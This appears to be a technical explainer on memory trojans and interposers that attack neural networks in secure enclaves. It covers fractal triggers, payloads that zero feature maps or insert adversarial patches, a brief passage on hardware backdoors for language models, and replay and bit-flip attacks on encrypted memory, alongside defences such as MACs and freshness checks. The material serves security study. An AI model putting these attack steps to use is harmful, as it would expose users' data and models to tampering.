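# Memory trojans between a trusted processor and its memory: attacks on neural networks in secure enclaves, and defences

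## What is a memory trojan, and why does an enclave depend on memory outside its chip?

A memory trojan is a malicious circuit on the path between a processor and its memory. It stays dormant until a condition chosen by its maker occurs, then reads, alters or drops the data passing through it. Neural networks expose more data to such a circuit than most programs do, because their weights and intermediate results rarely fit on the processor chip and have to be sent to memory outside it. This is still true when the network runs in an enclave, a protected compartment inside the processor. Current server processors encrypt the data before it leaves the chip, which prevents many attacks, but some attacks published since 2024 succeed despite the encryption.

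### What an enclave promises

An enclave is a computation that the processor isolates from other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several virtual machines). The general term is trusted execution environment. Enclaves are for people who want to compute on somebody else's machine. A hospital may want to run a diagnostic network on patients' scans in a public cloud, or a developer may want to sell the use of a model without giving its weights to the server's owner. On an ordinary server, both would have to trust the operating system and the hypervisor, since either can read all of the memory. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a program or part of one, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine.

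*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists three guarantees for AMD's version. The hypervisor never holds the encryption key for the virtual machine's memory, so it sees only ciphertext. A virtual machine that reads one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The virtual machine can also prove to a remote party what code it is running. Availability is deliberately left out because whoever controls the power can always turn the machine off.

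Attestation proves to a remote verifier which code the processor loaded. A small security processor on AMD's chip computes a cryptographic hash of the virtual machine's starting contents and signs a report that contains it. The signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets when it makes the chip, and the verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates. If the check succeeds, the verifier knows that a genuine AMD processor loaded exactly the code that was hashed. A backdoored image also gets a valid report, because attestation identifies the code without checking whether it is safe.

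The verifier also learns very little about what sits between the processor and the memory. AMD's firmware now tests at start-up for aliasing, where two addresses that should be distinct lead to the same place in memory, and the attestation report includes the result. But a start-up test cannot detect a device that begins to misbehave later. Intel (2025) advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they rely on, and adds that owners can show during attestation which machines are theirs. This helps the customer establish who has custody of the machine, but it doesn't involve inspecting the hardware.

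### The path to memory

The processor's cores compute on values in registers and caches, which are small, fast stores on the chip. When a value is not there, the core sends a request with an address to the memory controller, which on current server processors is a circuit on the same chip. The controller turns the request into memory commands, sends them over the memory bus (the wires on the motherboard) and returns the value to the core. The bus leads to the memory module, a removable board with several DRAM chips that store the data. In *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe a typical bus as 64 bits wide and moving eight 64-bit words in a burst, so that one request fetches or stores 64 bytes.

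In SEV-SNP, the encryption engine is part of the memory controller, so data are plaintext in the caches and ciphertext once they leave the processor package. This kind of encryption hides little besides the contents of memory. Someone who can probe the bus still sees the addresses, the timing, and whether each request is a read or a write, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) note in their review of attacks on neural-network chips, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*.

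### One image on its way through a network

We can see how much of a neural network crosses the bus by following a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels through a small convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, made of weights set during training, over its input. The output is a feature map (also called the layer's activations), which becomes the input of the next layer. Pooling steps shrink the feature map. At the end, a fully connected layer, in which every input value has its own weight for every output, turns the last feature map into one score per class.

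The picture itself has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. At one byte per value that is 192 KB, or 3,072 requests of 64 bytes. For an invented but ordinary network with 1,000 classes, the rest of the arithmetic looks like this:

| Step | Weights | Values in the output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 | 1,728 | 4,194,304 |
| Pooling to 128 × 128 | none | 1,048,576 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 | 36,864 | 1,048,576 |
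| Pooling to 32 × 32 | none | 65,536 |
| Fully connected layer | 65,536,000 | 1,000 |

According to Hu and colleagues, the on-chip buffers of typical accelerators (chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic) total about 100 to 300 KB. The picture might just fit, but the first feature map, at 4 MB, is about fourteen times too large for even a 300 KB buffer, and the last layer's weights are more than 200 times too large. So the accelerator works in pieces. It reads part of the picture and some weights, computes, writes finished parts of the feature map to memory outside the chip when the buffer fills up, and reads them back when the next layer needs them.

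Three kinds of data therefore cross the bus, and an attacker may want each for a different reason. The input belongs to the user and may be private. The weights are often the developer's most valuable property, and they travel only into the chip while the model is in use. Feature maps travel in both directions, so if someone changes a value on its way out, the chip reads the altered value back and it feeds into every later layer. If every value in the example crosses once in each direction it needs, the input image makes up about 0.3 per cent of what the chip reads. That agrees with the simulations of Hu and colleagues, in which the input image was below 1 per cent of read traffic in all the networks they tried, and below 0.2 per cent for VGG, which has an especially large set of weights.

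Enclaves on server processors have far more on-chip memory than these accelerators, with caches from tens of megabytes to roughly a gigabyte, but a language model with 70 billion weights needs 70 GB at one byte per weight. Putting the memory in the same package as the processor, as makers of graphics processors do with stacked high-bandwidth memory, gives partial protection. Lee and colleagues observe that some threat models then count the memory as trusted because there is no exposed bus to probe. Sharing a package removes the easiest place to attach a device, but it doesn't protect against a malicious circuit that was in the memory controller or the memory chip from the start.

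### Triggers and payloads

*Hardware Trojans*, a literature review by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby for Australia's defence research organisation, defines a hardware trojan as a malicious and intentional modification of an electronic circuit or design that makes the device behave incorrectly in operation. Most trojans have two parts: a trigger that detects a particular condition, and a payload that then does the harm. The trigger makes a trojan hard to find because manufacturers test a chip for a limited time on a limited set of inputs, and a rare enough condition will not occur during those tests.

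*Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) sorts the triggers used against neural networks by what sets them off, which may be a hidden extra pin, something in the current input, or a particular sequence of inputs. Data written to memory can also be a trigger. *TrappeD* (2020), which proposes trojans for DRAM chips, describes an earlier design for on-chip memory that corrupts a stored bit when an unusual data pattern appears at a preselected address elsewhere in the memory. Standard factory tests do not write that pattern to that address.

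In a recent example on real hardware, *FINN-Tro* (2026) adds a trojan to an accelerator while an automated tool is generating the circuit from a trained network. A counter triggers the trojan, and its payloads tamper with the network's final scores, for instance by swapping them. The trojan went through the whole design flow undetected and lowered accuracy on a working board, at almost unchanged speed. It is not a memory trojan, though, because it sits in the arithmetic of the last layer, and the term covers only trojans in the memory controller, on the memory bus or in the memory device.

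Memory trojans were studied before they were used against neural networks. Chenoweth, Indrakanti and Buckland studied one that targeted a firewall, a system that filters network traffic. They called it an "emulated Memory Trojan" in their title, as they imitated the trojan's behaviour without having a chip made with one inside. In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues conclude from this work that a trojan can hook into memory reads and writes, but that changing a value on its way to memory is difficult because a write leaves so little time. They nevertheless call the memory trojan "easy to implement", which seems more than an emulation can support.

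### Four places for an attacker

What a trojan can do depends mainly on which side of the encryption engine it is on. For an enclave with encrypted memory, there are four positions to distinguish.

| Position | What passes there | Who could put something there |
|---|---|---|
| Memory controller, before encryption | Plaintext, addresses, commands | Supplier of the controller's design, the chip's own designers, the factory |
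| Memory controller, after encryption | Ciphertext, addresses, commands | Supplier of the controller's design, the chip's own designers, the factory |
| Memory bus | Ciphertext, addresses, commands | Assembler of the board or module, shipper, data-centre staff |
| Memory device | The ciphertext it stores, and the commands it receives | Designer or factory of the memory chip, or anyone able to swap the module |

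The two positions in the controller give an attacker very different powers, though they may be close together on the chip. A trojan placed before the encryption engine can read the weights unencrypted. If it changes a value, the engine encrypts the changed value correctly, and any protection applied later will accept it as valid. A trojan placed after the engine can read only ciphertext, so it can do little more than a device on the bus could.

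To tamper with the controller, an attacker needs a place in the supply chain. Chip companies buy finished design blocks from other firms and send their designs to outside factories, so the research assumes attackers at these suppliers. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), a foundry or design supplier tampers with the circuit before fabrication and must then avoid detection in the honest company's final tests. *HAMLOCK* (2025) also considers trojans inserted during layout or fabrication. Both papers assume a malicious supplier to study what one could do, so they don't show how common such suppliers are.

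The bus is much easier to attack. An interposer is a small board that fits between a memory module and its socket, where it can read or change the traffic. It occupies the same position as a memory trojan and can do the same kinds of harm, though it is not strictly a trojan because the circuits on either side are unmodified. In 2025, KU Leuven in Belgium announced that its researchers had used a module costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive data from protected cloud servers, given limited physical access to the motherboard. TEE.fail, another 2025 attack, also requires the attacker to have compromised the operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

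A trojan inside a memory chip can access less data than one on the bus, because a module usually spreads each request over several chips. With eight chips on a 64-bit bus, each handles 8 of a request's 64 bytes. But the chip controls how it stores its data, and the designs in *TrappeD* exploit this. Some leak stored data, and others cause errors by interfering with the refresh cycle, the periodic rewriting that DRAM needs to keep its contents.

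Both major vendors of server processors say their enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks, SecurityWeek reported when the KU Leuven team published its work. Asad and colleagues draw AMD's trust boundary around the processor package and treat the memory and bus as untrusted, but they also say that customers must trust whoever hosts the running machine not to tamper with that bus. In a cloud, the host usually also operates the hypervisor, so the customer must trust the same company as host that it is supposed to distrust as hypervisor operator. Asad and colleagues also count technicians with access to switched-off machines as untrusted. Such a technician could presumably fit an interposer while the machine was off, and it would start working when the power came back.

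### The claim from 2021

Xu and colleagues recommend enclaves as a partial remedy for hardware attacks on neural networks, and discuss trojans in two sentences. They reason that nobody can add a trojan to the network directly, because the hardware underneath an enclave is treated as trusted. But a trojan "could still be inserted between the trusted processor and the peripheral memory devices". Read literally, this refers to the bus, and perhaps also to the memory module connected to it.

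Xu and colleagues cite only one paper for this claim, by Zhao and colleagues, whose trojan is in the memory controller rather than the bus or the memory module. The attacker supplies the controller as a ready-made design block, which becomes part of the accelerator chip. In older computers, where the memory controller was a separate chip on the motherboard, the difference would hardly matter. In a current server processor, the controller is inside the boundary that the enclave's designers trust, so a trojan there violates the assumption from which Xu and colleagues start. Zhao and colleagues also don't describe an enclave or any memory encryption, and their trojan recognises its trigger by examining the pixels of the input image as they arrive from memory. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from attackers who control only the bus or the memory module and find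 ciphertext there.

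## How did the first memory trojans against neural networks work?

The earliest memory trojans aimed at neural networks appeared in two papers. Zhao and colleagues presented the first in 2019 at Design, Automation and Test in Europe, a chip-design conference. Hu and colleagues, including many of the same people, extended it in a journal article published online in 2020 and in print in June 2021. In both papers, the target is an accelerator that classifies images. The attacker shows it a picture with a particular geometric pattern, the trojan detects the pattern as it arrives from memory, and the network starts giving wrong answers.

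### What the attacker controls

According to Hu and colleagues, the attackers in three earlier trojan designs needed access to the hardware, the network and the toolchain (the software that translates a trained network into instructions for a particular accelerator). In their own design, the attacker supplies only the memory controller, and the network, the toolchain and the arithmetic circuits all work as their makers intended.

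From inside the controller, the trojan can read every request and change data going in either direction. It has no information about which network is running or where in memory the picture is stored, so it first has to identify the requests that carry the picture. Because the picture is such a small share of what the chip reads, testing every request for the trigger pattern would waste power and set the trojan off by accident far more often.

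### Finding the picture in the traffic

An accelerator takes one picture, or one batch of pictures, through the network from the first layer to the last before fetching the next. The data that come after the last layer therefore include a new picture, so a trojan can predict when one will arrive if it can detect that the last layer is running.

Zhao and colleagues observed in the memory traffic of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that the accelerator keeps a layer's output in its on-chip buffer while there is room, and mostly writes to outside memory towards the end of the layer. The trojan therefore separates the layers by counting writes over a short stretch of traffic and taking a high count as a sign that a layer is ending.

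This rule seems unreliable for layers with large outputs. The first feature map in the previous section's example network is far larger than the buffer, so the buffer would presumably fill and drain many times within a single layer. False boundaries may not matter much, though, because the next step uses only the ratio of reads to writes, which should be similar in two halves of the same layer.

A fully connected layer reads a great many weights and then writes very little. In a convolutional layer, by contrast, a few thousand weights can produce a feature map with millions of values. For the example network the ratios look like this, if each value crosses the bus once whenever a step needs it:

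| Step | Values read | Values written | Reads per write |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First convolution | 198,336 | 4,194,304 | 0.05 |
| Pooling | 4,194,304 | 1,048,576 | 4 |
| Second convolution | 1,085,440 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| Pooling | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16 |
| Fully connected layer | 65,601,536 | 1,000 | 65,602 |
| First convolution, next picture | 198,336 | 4,194,304 | 0.05 |

When the next picture begins, the ratio falls by a factor of more than a million. Real accelerators fetch many values more than once, so their ratios differ from these, but Hu and colleagues found the same sharp drop in simulations of three accelerator configurations: one modelled on Google's TPU, one on the research chip Eyeriss, and the simulator's default. The networks included VGG, ResNet, GoogLeNet, several MobileNets and a version of VGG with convolutions in place of its first two fully connected layers. The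 ratio fell by several orders of magnitude after the last layer, while between most neighbouring layers it rose, or fell by a factor of less than two.

The 2019 trojan compared each layer's ratio with a fixed cut-off, whereas the 2020 version looked for a sudden fall in the ratio. The change makes sense because the ratios vary between networks and accelerators. After the fall, nearly everything the chip reads is part of the input picture, because the first layer has few weights.

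Finding the end of a network is probably the best supported step in the design, because other researchers have used the same kind of information for much more ambitious goals. Lee and colleagues explain that a read from an address the chip has just written to shows where one layer's output becomes the next layer's input. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit indirect leaks, describes an attack that uses memory accesses to reconstruct a convolutional network's structure and then its weights.

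### A fractal as the trigger

Before an image reaches the accelerator's memory, the camera's sensor adds noise, software may rotate, shrink or crop the image, and the memory system splits it into 64-byte requests. An earlier accelerator trojan used marked pixels at a fixed position as its trigger, but cropping or noise can destroy such a marker. A circuit that recognised an object in the image would tolerate both, but it would be far too large to hide.

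Both papers use a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, as the trigger. Their example is a Sierpinski pattern, which still looks like itself when shrunk or cropped. The trojan converts each small piece of the picture to black and white and keeps the first piece with a suitable share of black pixels as a reference. It then counts how many later pieces match the reference almost pixel for pixel. Ordinary photographs rarely contain many near-identical pieces, so a high count indicates that the trigger is present.

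Hu and colleagues started from a fractal of 900 by 900 pixels, processed it in various ways and measured how often the trojan still recognised it:

| Processing | Trojan fired |
|---|---:|
| Crop to 800 × 800 | about 100% |
| Crop to 256 × 256 | about 89% |
| Shrink to 300 × 300, then crop to 256 × 256 | about 95% |
| Rotation by up to 20 degrees | 100% |
| Rotation by up to 40 degrees | 97.3% |
| Blur | almost 100% |
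| Light combination: crop to 800 × 800, rotation up to 20 degrees, blur | about 100% |
| Heavy combination: crop to 256 × 256, rotation up to 40 degrees, blur | 91% |

The heavy combination adds rotation and blur to the tightest crop, yet it scored slightly better than the crop alone. The paper does not report the number of trials, so the difference may be chance. I would conclude only that the success rate in the hard cases is roughly nine in ten.

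Accidental triggers are a risk to the attacker, because an owner who sees failures on ordinary pictures may investigate. On the 1,281,167 photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers, a trojan with one reference fired on about 256, or 0.02 per cent. (The text of the 2019 paper gives 0.2 per cent, but its table and the later paper both give 0.02 per cent.) At that rate, a camera that delivers 30 pictures a second would trigger the trojan by accident about every three minutes. With two references, the trojan fired on none of the photographs.

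Zero accidental triggers in 1.28 million pictures is a good result, but the true rate could still be 2 in a million, which at 30 pictures a second would mean an accident every four or five hours. Hu and colleagues expect the real rate to be much lower, since two tests that each fail 2 times in 10,000 should fail together only 4 times in 100 million. This assumes that the tests fail independently, and ImageNet is too small to check it. The papers also report no accidents on two collections of 60,000 pictures each, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Accidents were unlikely there anyway, because those pictures measure at most 32 by 32 pixels and each has only about sixteen pieces to compare.

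Another doubt is about how pictures are stored in memory. Both papers treat the 64 bytes of a request as a square of 8 by 8 pixels. But software often stores pictures row by row, with each pixel's three colour values side by side, so 64 bytes hold a strip about 21 pixels long. Hu and colleagues argue that the trigger works with any layout because it doesn't depend on markers at exact positions. But the only layout test they mention is for one of the payloads.

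### Zeroing parts of the feature maps

The payload that both papers share damages feature maps on their way to memory. Because a write leaves so little time, the trojan simply sets randomly chosen values to zero:

f′ = f ⊙ mask

Here f is the feature map a layer has produced, and mask is an array of the same size with zeros at random positions and ones elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means multiplying each value in f by the value at the same position in mask. If f is (5, 2, 7, 4) and mask is (1, 0, 1, 1), memory receives (5, 0, 7, 4).

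A payload that affects only writes leaves the weights intact, so the network recovers as soon as the payload switches off. In the 2020 design, the payload stays active for a preset time after the trigger, so the attacker can show the fractal once and disrupt the network's processing of the pictures that follow.

To measure the damage, both teams simulated the zeroing in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and ran AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet34 on ImageNet pictures. Zeroing 30 per cent of the data in the convolutional layers cut ResNet's accuracy by 95 per cent. Hu and colleagues put the normal accuracy of the ResNet family at about 73 per cent, so this cut would leave roughly 4 per cent.

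In the fully connected layers, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of zeros. Hu and colleagues attribute this to these layers being near the output, where an error passes through fewer nonlinear steps. An attacker could use this relationship to choose how much to reduce accuracy. A loss of a few points could be mistaken for the normal performance of a mediocre model, unlike a collapse to 4 per cent.

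### Making the network give a chosen answer

Zeroing makes the network give a wrong answer but doesn't control which one. The 2020 paper adds a targeted payload, which alters the picture as the chip reads it. Storing a substitute picture of the desired class in the controller would take up about 0.085 square millimetres for 224 by 224 pixels, roughly a hundred times the area of the whole zeroing trojan. Smaller pictures need less room, but the attack almost never succeeded when Hu and colleagues shrank them to 32 by 32 or 16 by 16 pixels.

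Hu and colleagues used adversarial patches, small patterns that make a classifier give a chosen label to almost any picture containing them. An optimisation procedure starts from a thumbnail of the target class, pastes it into many training pictures, and adjusts its pixels step by step to raise the average log-probability of the target label. They tuned their patches on VGG11, ResNet18, InceptionV3 and ResNet101 together.

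A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers only half a per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, which is normally too little. Earlier work had found success rates below 10 per cent even for patches a tenth the size of the picture. The trojan compensates by blanking the area around the patch:

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

In this formula, x is the original picture and p is the patch. The mask m is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, while M is 1 over a much larger area that includes the patch. An ordinary adversarial patch would use m in both places, leaving the surroundings visible. Using M leaves less of the original picture to counteract the patch's effect on the classifier.

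The test used ten patches with different target labels, each placed at random positions in 1,000 pictures. An attempt succeeded only if the network chose the target label from 1,000 options. On the four networks used to make the patches, more than 80 per cent of attempts succeeded. On four others (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet34 and ResNet152), more than 60 per cent did. Without blanking the area around the patch, success stayed below 2 per cent on all eight networks, so a patch this small is nearly useless on its own.

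The result on the other four networks is weaker evidence than it first appears that the attack works without knowledge of the model. All four belong to the VGG and ResNet families, and the attacker had tuned the patches on members of both. The paper does not test a network of an unrelated design. An attacker would also have to know or guess which labels the network uses.

The attack in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) requires even less information: the attacker needs to know only that the network classifies images. Malware or a trojan in the accelerator adds a faint noise pattern to the whole picture just before the first convolution, and the same pattern misleads many different image classifiers. The attacker doesn't have to search through memory traffic, but must compromise the accelerator or its software,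 which a supplier of memory controllers may not be able to do.

### How far the tests go

Hu and colleagues estimated the trojan's size by writing it in a hardware description language and running it through a synthesis tool for a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. The zeroing version needs 807 square micrometres, or 0.09 per cent of the memory controller, and the trigger takes up almost all of that. The patch version needs 2,161 square micrometres, or 0.24 per cent. Either would take up less than a thousandth of one per cent of an accelerator the size of Google's first TPU.

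The controller's area comes from a simulation in the 2019 paper that assumed a finer, 22-nanometre process. Because the processes differ, the comparison overstates the trojan's size relative to the controller.

Nobody manufactured the trojan or ran it in a working accelerator. The researchers tested its parts separately and never ran the whole attack, from a fractal to a wrong answer. They checked the search for the last layer on simulated traffic, the recognition of the fractal on picture data they assumed had already been located, and the payloads in PyTorch. If the search missed one picture in ten, for example, the 91 per cent success rate under heavy processing would drop to about 82 per cent.

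The word "practical" in the 2020 paper's title refers to how little the attacker has to know and control, and it is fair in that sense. *Evil from Within* (2023) went further in demonstrating an attack on hardware by implanting a trojan in a commercial Xilinx accelerator, though not in its memory controller.

The 2020 paper, like its predecessor, involves no enclave and no memory encryption. The trojan relies most on readable memory when it handles the image. It has to read actual pixels to recognise the fractal, and to insert a patch it has to write pixels that the chip will process as part of the picture. To find the last layer, it needs only the sequence of reads and writes. Zhao and colleagues name oblivious RAM, which disguises this sequence, as a possible defence, but consider its overhead too high for accelerators.

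The search also assumes that the network is an image classifier that ends in a fully connected layer. Networks that label every pixel of an image often end in a convolution, and there may be no cliff after such a layer. Some accelerators compute several convolutional layers together to reduce memory traffic, but both papers argue that this does not hinder the attack, because these accelerators still handle the fully connected layers separately.

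### Would the search work on a transformer?

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, each of which behaves like a fully connected layer. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These two phases use the memory very differently.

When a language model generates text, the ratio of reads to writes no longer identifies the last layer. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs reads about n × m weights and writes m values, so its ratio is about n. If most layers have 8,192 inputs, the ratio is about 8,192 in nearly every layer, including the last. *Reimagining Memory Access for LLM Inference* (2025) notes that each new token requires a pass through all the weights, layer by layer. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *Who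 Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives figures of 140 GB of weights per token and less than 1.4 GB of everything else.

Writes also become rare, which makes it harder to search for layer boundaries. The feature map of a single token has 8,192 values at two bytes each, so it takes up 16 KB and may never leave the chip. The chip does have to store the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them. *BitROM* (2025) describes one write to this cache per generated token, and reads that increase as the text gets longer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cache can rival or exceed the size of the weights when the text is long, but this mostly adds reads and so keeps the ratio of reads to writes high.

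An attacker may still be able to tell the layers apart by their regular repetition. *Energon* (2025) reports that transformers leave a staircase-like pattern in the power consumption of graphics processors, more distinctive than that of convolutional networks, and that a single recording is enough to infer the layers. Memory traffic is a different signal from power consumption, but it could well show the same repetition.

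A trojan might also be able to detect a new prompt. When the chip processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens together, it can read each weight once for all of them, but it produces 1,000 times as many outputs. If those outputs go to memory, a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has a read-to-write ratio of about 9, compared with 8,192 during generation. The ratio would then fall nearly 900-fold between the end of one answer and the start of the next prompt, much like the drop in a convolutional network. This assumes the machine serves one user at a time. Cloud servers usually process requests from many users together, which would make the change less distinct.

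Transformers that classify images are an intermediate case because they still end in a small fully connected layer. One common design cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each square by 768 numbers. For this design, the same counting gives a ratio of about 769 in the last layer and 5 in the first. This roughly 150-fold difference is well below the cut-off that Hu and colleagues chose for convolutional networks.

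Even if the search worked on a language model, the trojan would need a new trigger, because text has no geometry to recognise. A payload that forces one chosen output would not transfer well either, because it can change a classifier's answer but cannot produce a coherent reply that fits the prompt. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, when they adapted *HAMLOCK* from image classifiers to language models. They place the trojan inside the accelerator and also edit the model's weights, so their attacker needs the access that Zhao and colleagues wanted to do without. *CacheTrap* (2025) is closer to a memory trojan in that it attacks a language model through its key-value cache, but it works by causing bit errors, without a malicious memory controller.

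No later paper appears to have tried the search through memory traffic on a transformer. The trojan attacks in Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, mostly concern computer vision under laboratory conditions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) still uses an attack on convolutional networks as its example of an attack through memory access patterns. The zeroing payload seems the part most likely to carry over to language models, because it requires no knowledge of what the values mean. During generation, though, most of what it could zero would be new entries in the key-value cache.

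## What can a trojan still do when the memory is encrypted?

A trojan on the memory bus cannot read encrypted weights and pictures, but it can still corrupt data or return old data. Most enclaves on current servers do not check, or only partly check, that the data coming back are the data the processor stored, so this tampering can go unnoticed.

### Three separate guarantees

Suppose a diagnostic network in an enclave writes its score for patient A's scan to memory, and later writes patient B's score to the same address. Confidentiality means nobody outside the chip learns either score. Integrity means the processor accepts only data it wrote to that address. Freshness means it accepts only the latest version, in this case patient B's score.

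Encryption can provide confidentiality without integrity. A trojan that changes the stored ciphertext can't read the score, but the processor decrypts the changed ciphertext into a different number and uses it. To detect such changes, the processor stores a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that it computes from the data and the address with a secret key. It recomputes the tag at every read, and if the ciphertext has changed, the new tag doesn't match the stored one.

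A tag of this kind doesn't provide freshness. If the trojan kept a copy of patient A's ciphertext and tag, it can return both when the processor reads patient B's score from the same address. The processor wrote them there earlier, so the tag is valid and patient B gets patient A's result. To detect this replay, the processor has to include a version number in the tag, increase it with every write, and prevent the trojan from resetting it to an earlier value.

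*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) gives a more serious example. An attacker runs a forged enclave, records its encrypted code, then starts the genuine enclave and replaces its encrypted code with the recording. Without protection against replay, the processor would run the forged code but report the genuine enclave's identity during attestation.

### Two ways to encrypt memory

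Enclaves mostly encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. The designs differ in how they apply it. Current Intel servers use a mode called AES-XTS:

C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is a block of plaintext and C is its ciphertext. The sign ⊕ means XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is a tweak, a value that the processor derives from the block's address with a second key, so the same 16 bytes produce different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same 16 bytes at the same address produce the same ciphertext until the key changes.

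The original version of SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, used counter mode:

C = P ⊕ AES(address, version)

In this mode, the processor applies AES to the address and version number instead of the data. This produces 16 bytes that look random, called a pad, which the processor XORs with the data. Gueron's design gives each 64-byte line a 56-bit version number, so each write uses a new pad and equal data look different every time. But the processor has to store and protect the version numbers. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out in *Securator* that AES-XTS uses no version numbers.

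### One line of weights

A 64-byte line is four AES blocks, each of which can hold 16 eight-bit weights or 8 sixteen-bit weights. Suppose a trojan flips one bit of ciphertext in the second block.

Under AES-XTS, the whole second block decrypts to random-looking bytes, and the other three blocks are unchanged. With eight-bit weights, each of the block's 16 weights has a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its value, so all 16 change in about 94 per cent of cases. The trojan can choose which block of weights to corrupt, but not the new values.

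Under counter mode without a MAC, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips only the matching bit of the plaintext, so the trojan can target any bit of a weight. For example, a weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −123 in the usual notation for signed numbers. Sixteen-bit weights can change far more. In bfloat16, a common format for neural networks, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶.

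If a model's weights are public, the trojan's maker can even choose exactly what a block decrypts to. If the block has ciphertext C and known content P, and the desired content is P′, then C ⊕ P ⊕ P′ decrypts to exactly P′. Without a MAC, counter mode is therefore much weaker against tampering than AES-XTS. Counter mode also depends on version numbers for confidentiality. If a trojan could make the processor use the same address and version twice, the two pads would be equal, and XORing the two ciphertexts would give the XOR of the two plaintexts.

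Random damage can also help an attacker. When the target is a single yes-or-no setting, a garbled block has an even chance of containing the desired value. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this in *DDRop* to switch on the debug mode of somebody else's confidential virtual machine.

### From watching to refusing service

A trojan that only watches the bus can still learn something from memory encrypted with AES-XTS, because the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Intel (2026) explains that an attacker who sees ciphertext many times can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block, matching ciphertexts to likely contents. AES-XTS works best against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief who removes the memory modules.

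A network's weights reveal little this way, since the enclave writes them once and then only reads them. Feature maps are more exposed because the network may write new ones to the same addresses for every picture. Many networks replace all negative values with zero, so a block of 16 eight-bit zeros is fairly common, and its ciphertext is the same each time. An attacker could guess from the most frequent ciphertext where a feature map is empty. The attacker could also tell when two pictures written to the same buffer are identical. Intel suggests that software mix fresh random values into the data at every write, which takes extra storage. Reusing the same random values would only enlarge the attacker's dictionary of ciphertexts.

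Moving a block to another address achieves little under either mode. The encryption depends on the address, so the moved block decrypts to noise, which the trojan could have produced more easily by flipping a bit.

Aliasing is more dangerous because it gives malicious software on the same machine a second route to the enclave's data. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes scalable SGX, the server version of SGX. If two addresses in its protected region led to the same memory location, a malicious enclave could get around the ownership checks and reach another enclave's memory. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because all enclaves on the machine use the same key.

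Intel's firmware, like AMD's, looks for such aliases only at start-up, and Johnson and colleagues say no added hardware could detect them later. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM, the KU Leuven team's attack, starts redirecting addresses only after start-up, so an attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

To replay data encrypted with AES-XTS, a trojan only needs to record old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly at its original address. Weights have an older version to replay only if the owner has loaded a new model over the old one. Inputs and feature maps change with every picture, so the trojan can replay earlier ones. An attacker can use this to feed the network a chosen picture. The attacker submits the picture, the trojan records its ciphertext, and later the trojan returns that ciphertext in place of another user's picture at the same address.

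Dropping a write has the same effect, and the trojan doesn't have to record anything because the old value is still in memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues built an interposer that does this on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. A MAC doesn't help if its tag is sent in the same write as the data, because dropping that write leaves the old data and its matching tag in memory.

Finally, a trojan can always deny service by not responding to memory requests, and integrity checks make denying service easier. In Gueron's design, a single failed check locks the memory controller and forces the machine to restart, so a trojan can stop the machine by flipping one bit.

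The table shows which moves still work against each level of protection. It assumes that the tag covers the address and is stored with the data.

| Move | No encryption | Encryption alone | With a MAC | With a MAC and freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contents | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| See addresses, timing, reads and writes | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Notice repeats at one address | Works | Works under XTS | Works under XTS | Works under XTS |
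| Write a chosen new value | Works | Works only in counter mode | Detected | Detected |
| Garble data | Works | Works | Detected | Detected |
| Move a block to another address | Works | Only garbles it | Detected | Detected |
| Change data through an alias | Works | Garbles or replays | Can only replay | Detected |
| Replay an old value | Works | Works | Works | Detected |
| Drop a write | Works | Works | Works | Detected at the next read |
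| Refuse service | Works | Works | Works | Works |

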